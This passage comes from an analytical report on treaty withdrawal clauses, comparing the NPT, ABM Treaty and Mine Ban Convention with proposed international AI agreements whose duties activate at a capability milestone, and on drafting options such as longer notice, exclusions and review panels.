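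Ford does not expect the Council to adopt Goldschmidt's plan. He argues that Russia and China tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly troubles the United States and its allies, and so want to keep withdrawal fairly easy for countries such as Iran. This is an American official's account of his country's rivals, but their conduct over North Korea in 2003 fits it. Both voted for Resolution 1887, but it required little of them.

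He therefore recommends that willing governments act without the Council. They could pass laws requiring sanctions on any violator that withdraws, declare with their allies that such a withdrawal threatens their common security, and put return clauses into all their nuclear agreements. No permanent member could veto these measures, but a withdrawing state could still trade with countries that had not adopted them.

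### The objection from non-aligned states

Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement oppose almost any measure that would make withdrawal harder. They regard the treaty as a bargain in which they renounced nuclear weapons partly in return for disarmament by the nuclear powers, and some see its indefinite extension in 1995 as renewing that bargain. They believe the nuclear powers have not kept their side. In their view, tightening Article X would rewrite a sovereign right that every party accepted when it joined, and would lock in only the states without nuclear weapons.

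The same grievance came up throughout the 2026 Review Conference. In UN Transcripts' *Main Committee II* (2026), Indonesia, speaking for the movement, calls for non-proliferation and disarmament efforts to proceed in parallel. Libya, speaking for the Arab Group, lists the nuclear powers' continued failure to meet their Article VI duties among the treaty's problems. *A Broken Bargain*, by the British-based security think tank BASIC, attributes the deeper strain to states treating the treaty's linked duties as separate.

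Ford replies that states without nuclear weapons are among the treaty's main beneficiaries, because they would have no nuclear weapons to deter a neighbour that left and built a bomb. He adds that reformers have often limited their proposals to violators, which would leave a state that had complied with the treaty as free to withdraw as before.

That is a good reason for a non-aligned government to want its neighbours held to the treaty, but it doesn't answer the complaint about changing the terms. Ford concedes that there is something "anomalous" about altering a withdrawal clause after states have ratified it. The complaint applies fully to Germany's bar on violators and to Goldschmidt's wider declaration. It applies little to Article 70, which was already law, or to conditions that a buyer accepts when it signs a supply contract.

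Withdrawal is also a poor way to punish the nuclear powers for keeping their weapons, because it would usually endanger the departing state's neighbours more than the nuclear powers. But the right to leave is one of the few means of pressure that non-nuclear states have, so it isn't surprising that they refuse to give it up without getting something in return.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The UN expected the conference to consider measures to address withdrawal, among other issues, according to UN Transcripts. The parties adopted no decision on these measures because, as at the previous two review conferences, they failed to agree on a final document.

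*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that on 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus on his eight-page draft and did not put it forward for adoption. One important obstacle was the sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

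In the final round the president also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, apparently because Russia objected. This displeased Japan and South Korea, among others. Even if the document had been agreed, it would not have mentioned the nuclear weapons of the only state to have left the treaty.

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. This gave the non-aligned states new evidence for their complaint. The next review conference is due in 2031.

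### Treaties that hold a party during a war

The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons combines the supreme-interests clause with twelve months' notice. If the departing state is a party to an armed conflict when the twelve months end, it remains bound until it no longer is. This rule was meant to stop governments from leaving when they would most want a nuclear weapon. No state has tried to leave the treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

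A similar rule has been tested in practice under the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. The convention has no supreme-interests condition, so a party may leave for any reason, as long as it explains its reasons fully to the other parties, the depositary and the Security Council, and waits six months. If the party is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over.

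Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would withdraw from the Mine Ban Convention. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention, and they argued that the Russian threat had made mines necessary for their defence. None was at war when its six-month notice period ended, so the withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which also delays withdrawal for states at war, in March 2025.

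The bar applies only to a state that is already fighting when its notice period ends, so it did not stop these five governments. It may even have encouraged them to hurry. A government that expects an invasion and thinks it may need mines has to give notice at least six months before the war begins, so it cannot wait for proof of the danger.

President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025 to take Ukraine out of the convention, but a withdrawal could not have taken effect while Russia's invasion continued. In July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention instead, and several other parties objected that the convention did not allow this.

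The objection is strong, because a state at war could otherwise escape the bar by calling its departure a suspension. The convention also has a rule for parties at war, so its drafters plainly foresaw that a party might be at war. That would weaken any argument by Ukraine that the invasion was an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances.

The bar gave the other parties firm grounds to say that Ukraine was still bound by the treaty, including its duty to destroy its stockpile, but it could not control what happened on the battlefield. The United States, which is not a party, had already agreed in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines.

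A similar bar in the NPT would most affect a state under attack. Iran could give notice and cite the bombing of its nuclear sites, but it would remain bound until the war ended. The attack would keep Iran in the treaty when it had the best reason to leave, and its enemies could prolong its obligations by continuing to fight. Cautious governments would probably hesitate to join a treaty on those terms.

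## How could the clause let a state leave an AI agreement when a milestone arrives?

An AI agreement could delay its most demanding duties until AI reaches a defined milestone, such as the automation of most AI research. If its drafters copied the supreme-interests clause from the arms control treaties, a party could cite the milestone as its extraordinary event and give notice as soon as it saw the milestone coming. With a short notice period, it could withdraw before the duties applied to it.

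Negotiators would have good reasons to write an agreement whose duties begin only at a milestone. Governments disagree about how near dangerous AI is, and a government that thinks it is far off gives up little by promising to stop at a point it doesn't expect to reach soon. Waiting also spares everyone restrictions that may turn out to be unnecessary. Under the NPT, by contrast, non-nuclear parties had to do without nuclear weapons from the day they joined.

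Finke mainly studies the reverse arrangement, in which states limit the computing power used to train AI from the start and relax the limit later. Finke also mentions restrictions tied directly to what AI can do, such as copying itself without help or performing a large share of today's mental work, but prefers limits on computing power for now, partly because nobody has defined capability levels that developers couldn't game.

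### What governments and companies had promised by December 2026

No government has yet joined an AI treaty with dormant duties of this kind. The two most prominent recent commitments are voluntary.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines are calendar dates and do not depend on what AI can do. The Accord contains promises by companies to one government and does not bind states to each other. A company could stop complying without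 a withdrawal clause, though it would break a public promise.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed it. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so it has no threshold that could trigger a duty. Because it is a declaration, governments can abandon it without notice.

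The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI is a treaty that legally binds the states that ratify it. But it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require parties to apply it to national security. Its duties do not depend on AI reaching a capability milestone, and a party can leave on three months' notice without giving a reason.

The nearest thing to a working milestone is a threshold in the safety policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The threshold covers AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that once it is met, the company plans to monitor its AI development more closely, do more security research and test its models systematically. The policy separately makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them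 unilaterally". An international agreement would be one way to apply such measures to everyone at once.

### Does the milestone give a party grounds to leave?

The argument that a milestone could become an exit has four steps:

1. The agreement's main duties lie dormant until AI reaches the milestone.
2. The milestone is extraordinary and related to the agreement's subject matter, because the drafters chose it for those qualities.
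3. Reaching the milestone makes it more valuable for a state to be free of the duties.
4. The event that activates the duties therefore also gives a party a ground for leaving, and a motive.

Agreements differ in how many duties lie dormant until a milestone arrives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would impose its main restrictions without waiting for a milestone. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, keep large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. The aim is to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. A party could still leave when it thought a breakthrough was near, but by then it would have forgone large training runs and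 let inspectors see its chips. Withdrawal is a bigger problem in an agreement that at first requires only reports and meetings and leaves all the demanding restrictions until later.

An event can be extraordinary even if the parties named it in advance and planned for it. The supreme-interests clause, unlike Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, does not exclude events that the parties foresaw, and an expected event can still be extraordinary because of its size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that can build itself as "a major development in the history of technology" and warns that it may come soon. Governments that had made such a development the trigger for their heaviest duties would find it awkward to call it ordinary when another party cited it as a reason to withdraw.

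The link to the subject matter is even easier to show, because an agreement about advanced AI plainly concerns the level of capability on which its duties depend.

The departing state must also decide that the milestone has jeopardized its supreme interests, which even an extraordinary milestone may not do. The state might have to argue that it fears what a rival will do next. The NPT's drafters declined to cover expected dangers of this kind when they left out Brazil's wording. But the United States justified leaving the ABM Treaty largely by citing such a danger, and Russia did not challenge the legality of the withdrawal.

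How much a state gains by leaving the agreement depends on what the milestone makes possible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast, because progress also comes from more computing power for training. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their work and this computing power matter equally, and the computing power is fixed, output grows with the square root of the work. The work would then have to speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithmic improvement, or about four to nine times.

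A government that accepted this reasoning would value one month of unrestricted research after the milestone as much as several months before it. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, the temptation to break the agreement would jump, while any penalty written into the agreement would stay at the level the drafters set years earlier. But the value of keeping rivals bound would rise too. A state would gain most by leaving if it could expect the others to keep observing the agreement, as South Korea and Japan did with the NPT after North Korea left.

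The fourth step therefore holds if a state believes it would gain more from its own freedom than it would lose from the freedom of others. The Americans were trying to solve a different problem in 1963 when they named a nuclear explosion as the trigger for withdrawal. The test ban's duties applied from the day the treaty took effect, so an explosion could have released a party from them but not activated them.

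### How many days would the duties apply?

Suppose a state gives notice on day *t*, the notice period lasts *N* days, and the duties activate on day *A*. The state leaves the agreement on day *t* + *N*, so the duties apply to it for *t* + *N* − *A* days, or not at all if it leaves before day *A*.

In this example, the state gives notice on day 0 and the milestone activates the duties on day 90.

| Notice period | Agreement with about this period | Days the duties apply |
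|---|---|---|
| 90 days | NPT | 0 |
| 120 days | Finke's proposed AI agreement | 30 |
| 180 days | ABM Treaty | 90 |
| 365 days | 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons | 275 |

A state that waited until activation day to give notice would have to observe the duties for the whole notice period. Giving notice a day earlier would shorten that time by a day, and a state that gave notice at least one full notice period before activation would avoid the duties completely. Lengthening the notice period from 90 to 365 days would therefore keep a state in the agreement for longer after it gave notice, and the state would have to predict the milestone a year ahead to avoid the duties entirely.

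A government would not know the activation date for certain, but it could give notice when the milestone seemed near, revoke the notice if progress slowed, and give notice again later. The law of treaties allows a state to revoke its notice. Each notice would alarm the other parties, as Iran's threats to leave the NPT have done, so a state probably could not do this often.

A departing state may also have to do less than the number of days it remains bound suggests. If an agreement gave parties 60 days after activation to shut down certain data centres, a state with 30 days left before its withdrawal took effect would be under the duty for those 30 days but could leave without having to shut anything down.

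A suspended notice would make the problem much worse. Suppose a state serves 89 days of a 90-day notice, then suspends it and remains a party. Years later, the day before the milestone activates the duties, it claims to resume the old notice, as North Korea did in 2003. If the other parties accepted the claim, the state would leave before the duties ever applied to it. If they insisted on a new notice, the duties would apply for 89 days. An AI agreement that copied the clause without mentioning suspension would not settle whether the state could resume its old notice.

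### How far could AI advance during a notice period?

The time that a notice period gives the other parties is worth less if AI advances quickly before it ends.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) offers one measure of how quickly AI is improving at research. In each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. A model that matches an expert's score with half the computing power for its experiments is rated twice as efficient. Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this human baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

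The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The table shows how much efficiency would grow if that trend held.

| Notice period | Growth at the central estimate | Growth at the slow and fast ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.5 to 3.4 times |
| 4 months | 2.5 times | 1.7 to 5.1 times |
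| 6 months | 4 times | 2.3 to 12 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 5.3 to 133 times |

The range for a year is too wide to use as a forecast. The trend also covers less than a year, and from 2023 to December 2025 the same measure doubled only every 14 months. Sherburn found no speed-up in the models' final scores, which have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. At that rate, scores would rise by about 15% during a three-month notice period and 77% during a one-year period. The two results are compatible because a small improvement in a score can save a lot of computing power if further experiments would have raised the score only slowly.

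Even so, a state could give notice when its models were useful research assistants and have much better ones by the time it left. A longer notice period would keep the duties in force for longer, but if they had not yet activated, the state could lawfully spend the whole period improving its models.

Finke recommends four months' notice for a different reason. The proposal addresses the risk that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to leave and stay ahead. This reasoning suits an agreement about computing power, where a rival has to build something large, but it is less useful if the milestone arrives through better algorithms on existing chips. Finke also notes that construction may become faster.

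### Who would see the milestone first?

The company that reached a milestone would probably have the earliest evidence of it. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that AI companies have been the main source of information about the technology and its risks.

They also use models that the public hasn't seen. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could conclude that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The faster pace becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

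METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined those models. Anthropic gave it internal test scores, training data, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

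Other governments could read that conclusion but not check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, and it would be just as serious under an international agreement, because evidence showing that a milestone had arrived might help other countries reach it.

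Access to private information did not remove the uncertainty either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the company's private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling that the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed it.

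On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. It had been uncertain in earlier filings. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies have legal reasons to disclose risks in such filings, which makes the admission credible but may also encourage them to warn too much.

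A dispute about timing could help a departing state. The company declared the threshold met 118 days after 15 July. If the threshold had been a milestone in an international agreement with 90 days' notice, a state that gave notice on 15 July would have left on 13 October, four weeks before the declaration. Other parties might have argued later that the duties had activated in July, but they would have had to prove it from records they could not see.

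Anthropic based its decision on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Its policy allows this, because the threshold requires that the company "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace caused substantially by AI. The filing justifies looking ahead on the grounds that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Tests show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished.

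An agreement that used the same test could activate its duties earlier, leaving states less time to escape them. But it would depend on forecasts, which are even harder for outsiders to verify than test results. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. A company or government that controlled the forecast could also influence when the duties take effect.

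Outsiders can still sometimes infer that a threshold has been crossed. On 6 November, four days before Anthropic declared the threshold met, Cotra concluded that the company had probably already crossed it, relying on METR's published findings and Anthropic's policy without having seen the unredacted report. Cotra could do this because Anthropic had invited METR in and let it publish its main conclusions. A government preparing to leave an agreement might not do the same.

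### The leader, the laggard and the outsider

A state whose companies reached the milestone first would be best placed to use the clause. It could learn about the milestone early if its companies told it or if it had the power to demand their data. It would choose when to give notice, and it might also delay the start of the duties by delaying disclosures. It would already have models that it could use as soon as it was free of the agreement.

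However, the leading state would have the weakest reason to give in its statement of events, because a government would find it hard to argue that its own companies' success has jeopardized the country. It could argue that rivals must be close behind, or that the agreement's duties would prevent it from defending itself, much as President Bush said that the ABM Treaty hindered missile defence. A clause that lets each state judge its own reasons might not stop it from leaving.

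Leaving would also put the leading state's advantage at risk. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States left an agreement and China followed, the United States would start the race only about six or seven months ahead. The leader might also want a short notice period, because it could lose most of its lead if it observed its duties for six months while a rival cheated.

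A laggard would have a much better case for leaving once a rival had AI that could do most AI research, because it could say that an event had already endangered its security. But it would probably learn of the milestone later than the leader, perhaps only when the leader announced it, and would then still be bound by the agreement for most or all of its notice period. It would also gain less from leaving at first, because it would not yet have such AI itself. Its best outcome might be an agreement that continued to restrain the leader.

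The laggard could quickly change its decision if the leader gave notice. In an agreement between two states, the leader's withdrawal would free both. In a larger agreement, the laggard would have to give notice itself, and because its notice period would start later, it would remain restricted after the leader was free. Early knowledge would therefore give the leader an advantage even if the agreement treated both states identically.

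AI progress by a state outside the agreement may give the parties their strongest reason to withdraw. Finke's main reason for including a withdrawal clause is that such a state might catch up. Finke would leave the clause out if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

If an agreement's duties began when any state in the world reached a milestone, a state outside the agreement could trigger duties that bound every party but not itself. The parties could then honestly say that their supreme interests were in danger, and a mass withdrawal might follow. If only the parties' own progress counted, an outsider could pass the milestone without triggering any duties. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must eventually cover all countries. They expect that an agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would hold only until the next closest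 developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

### Would states really leave at that point?

A milestone might frighten governments into staying. If AI could improve itself, the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent would be much closer, and a government that feared losing control of AI would have little reason to join a race. Earlier shocks, such as China's first nuclear test and North Korea's exit from the NPT, did not lead other states to withdraw.

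Anthropic's conduct gives this objection some support. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that on 30 November, less than three weeks after the company declared its threshold met, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait for each new frontier model. During that time, the model may not help to improve the next one. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require frontier AI companies to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that a developer may accept more restraint if its competitors must do the same, which is a good reason to stay in an agreement.

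But people who fear a milestone do not always slow down as they approach it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) notes that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, although Amodei had called for a slowdown. A government may be just as divided. The milestone would strengthen the case for keeping the agreement among those who mainly fear losing control of AI, and the case for leaving before the duties applied among those who mainly fear that a rival will win.

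A state set on leaving could also ignore the agreement, but whether it leaves lawfully may matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Finke assumes that the great powers would have no physical means of stopping each other's AI development and would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. A lawful withdrawal avoids much of that damage. If the parties could switch off one another's AI chips, as some researchers have proposed, a departing state would also risk losing the use of its chips, and the wording of the withdrawal clause would matter less.

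The clause could also help the remaining parties, because a state that used it would have to announce its departure, while a state that cheated secretly would give no warning. In an agreement with dormant duties, the notice might be the first public sign that a milestone was near. Even 90 days' notice would let the other parties question the departing state, examine their own companies' progress and perhaps negotiate, as the United States did with North Korea in 1993. By then, however, the departing state might already have most of what it wanted.

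The most practical objection is that states may refuse to sign without a way out. Finke argues that governments are likely to change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects, and that a state with no acceptable exit is more likely to break the agreement. In Finke's comparison of ways to end or relax an AI agreement, withdrawal for extraordinary events scores high on preserving sovereignty but low on verifiability and on tracking the real level of risk. The clause therefore reassures governments when they sign but does little to help them judge whether another party's departure is justified.

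That reassurance also has a limit, because if one government could leave before its duties applied, so could the others. A government might then see little point in accepting years of inspections in exchange for the others' promises. The right to leave would be less of a problem if drafters could prevent a state from using it just before the duties began.

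## What drafting could keep a milestone from becoming an exit?

Drafters can't stop a government from leaving if it is willing to break the agreement, but they can decide how much notice it must give to leave lawfully, what it must hand over first and which reasons justify withdrawal. Two published proposals for AI agreements make some of these choices in detail, and both keep the supreme-interests clause. One requires twelve months' notice and the other requires four months'. Neither includes duties that take effect only when a milestone is reached, so their withdrawal terms would need changes to suit an agreement with such duties.

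### Twelve months to give up the chips

Article XV of the superintelligence agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues repeats the supreme-interests wording almost exactly. A departing state must give twelve months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate the agreement's inspections. The article doesn't require a statement of the extraordinary events behind the withdrawal, although nearly every arms control treaty since the NPT has required one, and the notes to the draft don't explain the omission.

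During the twelve months, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either permanently disable its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or send them abroad to a place the agreement's Executive Council approves. A covered cluster is any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A departing state would therefore lose almost all its AI data centres, including those that only run existing models.

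Article XII would still apply to the state after it left. It allows "Protective Actions" against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

Scher and colleagues wanted barriers to withdrawal because they feared that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow. They also noted that sanctions hadn't stopped North Korea's weapons programme. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they work, presents "orderly withdrawal" as one of the draft's ways to avert military conflict. Other states have less reason to attack a state that has given up its chips under inspection.

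The handover falls due while the state is still a party, so refusing it would breach the agreement. But the draft doesn't make withdrawal depend on the handover. A state could keep its chips, wait out the twelve months and announce that it had left. The other parties would then have to argue about whether a broken procedural duty invalidates a withdrawal, as lawyers did over North Korea. Drafters could prevent this by adding that no withdrawal takes effect until inspectors certify the handover.

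The Protective Actions have a weaker legal basis. Scher and colleagues cite the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a former party. But the Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, and could have done so if the NPT had never existed. The Charter also restricts the use of force and prevails over other treaties, so an AI agreement could not by itself make a strike on a former party lawful. The draft's parties promise not to retaliate against proportionate Protective Actions, but that promise would no longer bind a state that had left.

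### Four months to keep up with an outsider

Finke chose four months so that the parties would be free of the computing limit before an outside state could finish a data centre for a training run of the same size. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre is twelve months, but Finke uses the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier facility of any size.

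On this reasoning, the parties cannot tolerate a notice period longer than the construction time. With twelve months' notice, they would still be under the limit eight months after the outsider's data centre opened. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, need a period long enough for inspectors to remove or disable a whole country's AI chips. They can accept a long wait because their coalition would deny chips to outsiders and might destroy a dangerous data centre, whereas Finke assumes the parties have no reliable way to prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power.

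Neither figure is very firm. Scher and colleagues call twelve months "ample time" but don't estimate how long the removal would take. Finke's four months are enough only if the parties discover the construction on its first day and give notice at once. If they discovered it two months later, they would withdraw from the treaty two months too late.

When an agreement's duties take effect only at a milestone, the party most likely to misuse the withdrawal clause is one whose own companies are approaching that milestone. Finke's four-month notice period would make it easier for that party to leave before the duties apply, so it is a poor choice for such an agreement, even if it suits a limit on computing power.

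The rest of Finke's proposal depends less on the clause. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke suggests dropping the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, citing the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputed withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is doubtful support, because Finke also reports that several parties broke it. Without the clause, a party could still claim a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. A likely example, according to Finke, is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. But Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, so mentioning that possibility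 in the agreement would weaken the claim.

### How Finke grades the clause

Finke grades seven ways of relaxing or ending an AI agreement on four criteria. Three of them bear directly on withdrawal.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Preservation of sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
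| No condition for relaxing the agreement | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks of advanced AI have been dealt with. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

The grades are Finke's own qualitative judgments. They don't come from a survey, a scoring rule or data on past treaties, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them. The low grade for accuracy is a little unfair, because a withdrawal clause is meant to protect a state whose circumstances have changed, whether or not AI has become safe. The low grade for verifiability is much easier to defend, since no other party can check what a government has "decided". Most changes to the clause would make withdrawal slower or easier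 to check, and would leave governments with less freedom.

### Excluding the milestone from the list of reasons

The simplest change is to add a sentence stating that neither a party's reaching a milestone nor the activation of duties is an extraordinary event. This sentence should be separate from the words "if it decides", so that a withdrawing government couldn't claim the right to also decide whether the exclusion applies. The exclusion shouldn't cover milestones reached by states outside the treaty, because those give the parties their best reason to withdraw.

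A similar sentence in the ABM Treaty might have excluded the spread of missile technology as an extraordinary event. In its 2001 note, the United States would then have had to rely on the attacks of 11 September, which had much less to do with missile defence. A sentence in the NPT excluding inspection demands would have left North Korea with only one of its two reasons in 1993, the military exercise. Both governments would have had weaker arguments, but probably neither would have stayed.

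A determined state could get around the exclusion by citing something else that happened at about the same time. It might accuse a rival of cheating, or say that the theft of a model had endangered its security. The exclusion would still be worth having. By signing, governments would give up only the right to cite an event they had planned for together, and the remaining parties could quote the text against a state that cited the event anyway.

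### Letting outsiders review the reasons

A panel could decide whether the departing state's reasons met the condition. Scher and colleagues would first have to add a statement of events to their draft, to give the panel something to review. Their dispute procedure is already fast. A party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and respond within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The dispute can then go to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Their departures would matter most, so one of them might end up judging its own case.

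An independent panel might well have rejected the American reasons for leaving the ABM Treaty in 2001, since most of them described a gradual development. That could have kept the United States in the treaty if it had respected the ruling, but the two superpowers would probably not have accepted such a panel in 1972. In 2003 a panel would probably have ruled that a military exercise ten years earlier could not justify North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. North Korea had already ignored the IAEA's Board and would presumably have ignored the panel too.

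A departing state could also use secrecy to defeat a review of its withdrawal from an AI treaty. It could say that the evidence of the danger it faces would help rivals build better AI, much as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. The panel would then have to accept or reject the state's claim of danger without seeing the evidence.

Binding review would be among the hardest terms to get governments to accept, because they have defended withdrawal as a sovereign right since 1963. Under a milder version, every party could leave, and the panel would only set the notice period. A party could leave after four months if it showed that an outside state was close to the milestone. Otherwise, it would have to wait twelve months. This would address Finke's worry about outsiders without giving a quick exit to a party that was about to reach the milestone itself.

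### What longer notice would change

Some options mainly affect the departure date. The table applies several of them to the American notice of 13 December 2001 and the North Korean announcement of 10 January 2003, assuming each government followed the rule.

| Rule | United States leaves the ABM Treaty | North Korea leaves the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 13 June 2002 | 11 January or 10 April 2003 (disputed) |
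| A suspended notice loses its elapsed time | 13 June 2002 | 10 April 2003 |
| Four months' notice | 13 April 2002 | 10 May 2003 |
| Twelve months' notice | 13 December 2002 | 10 January 2004 |
| Five-year terms with no early exit | October 2002 | March 2005 |

The last row counts five-year terms from the treaties' entry into force, in October 1972 and March 1970. All but the last two rows give dates within a few months of the actual ones. Under every rule in the table, North Korea would have been outside the treaty before its first nuclear test in October 2006.

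Twelve months' notice would have given Congress until December 2002 to oppose the American withdrawal. The court dismissed the House members' lawsuit on 30 December, so its ruling would still have come slightly too late. North Korea would have been in breach for a year instead of three months, but it had already expelled the inspectors.

A longer notice period would be more effective in an agreement with a milestone, provided it exceeded the activation delay (the time between a declaration that the milestone has been reached and the start of the duties). Otherwise a party could wait for the declaration, give notice and leave before the duties began.

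The notice period should also allow for a government privately learning of the milestone before it is declared. Suppose a government learns of it *L* days before the declaration and gives notice at once. If the notice period is *N* days and the duties take effect *D* days after the declaration, they will bind that government for *N* − *L* − *D* days, or not at all if this is zero or less.

Anthropic declared its threshold met 118 days after the date on which METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed it. With *L* at 118 and an activation delay of 90 days, a party could escape the duties completely under any notice period of up to 208 days, including Finke's four months and the ABM Treaty's six. Under twelve months' notice, the duties would bind it for 157 days. Starting them on the day of the declaration would add another 90 days.

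A state with good forecasts could defeat even a long notice period by giving notice earlier. It could also delay the declaration that the milestone has been reached if its own companies held the evidence, so the declaration should not depend on the state whose companies are ahead. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty in which a committee of experts would, if necessary, decide when artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people.

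Long notice would make some governments reluctant to sign. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* analyses low exit costs as a concession that states can offer a rising power to reach agreement. A country that was behind in AI but expected to catch up might demand that concession. The leading country might also want an easy exit, to protect its lead.

### Closing the door after activation

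Drafters could also bar parties from giving notice of withdrawal once the duties activate. A party would then have to observe the duties for as long as the bar lasted, perhaps a year.

The bar should apply to pending notices as well as new ones, so that no withdrawal could take effect during the year after activation. Otherwise, it would miss a state that had given notice the day before activation. Under this rule, a state that had guessed the date slightly wrong would have to wait the full year instead of a few weeks.

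This would have changed nothing in 2002 or 2003, because the main duties of the ABM Treaty and the NPT applied from the start. The closest equivalent would have been a rule that no state could leave the NPT while refusing an inspection. North Korea gave its 1993 notice about two weeks after the IAEA's Board backed a special inspection, and it never allowed that inspection. Under such a rule, it would still have been a party in 2006, and its nuclear test would have broken the treaty.

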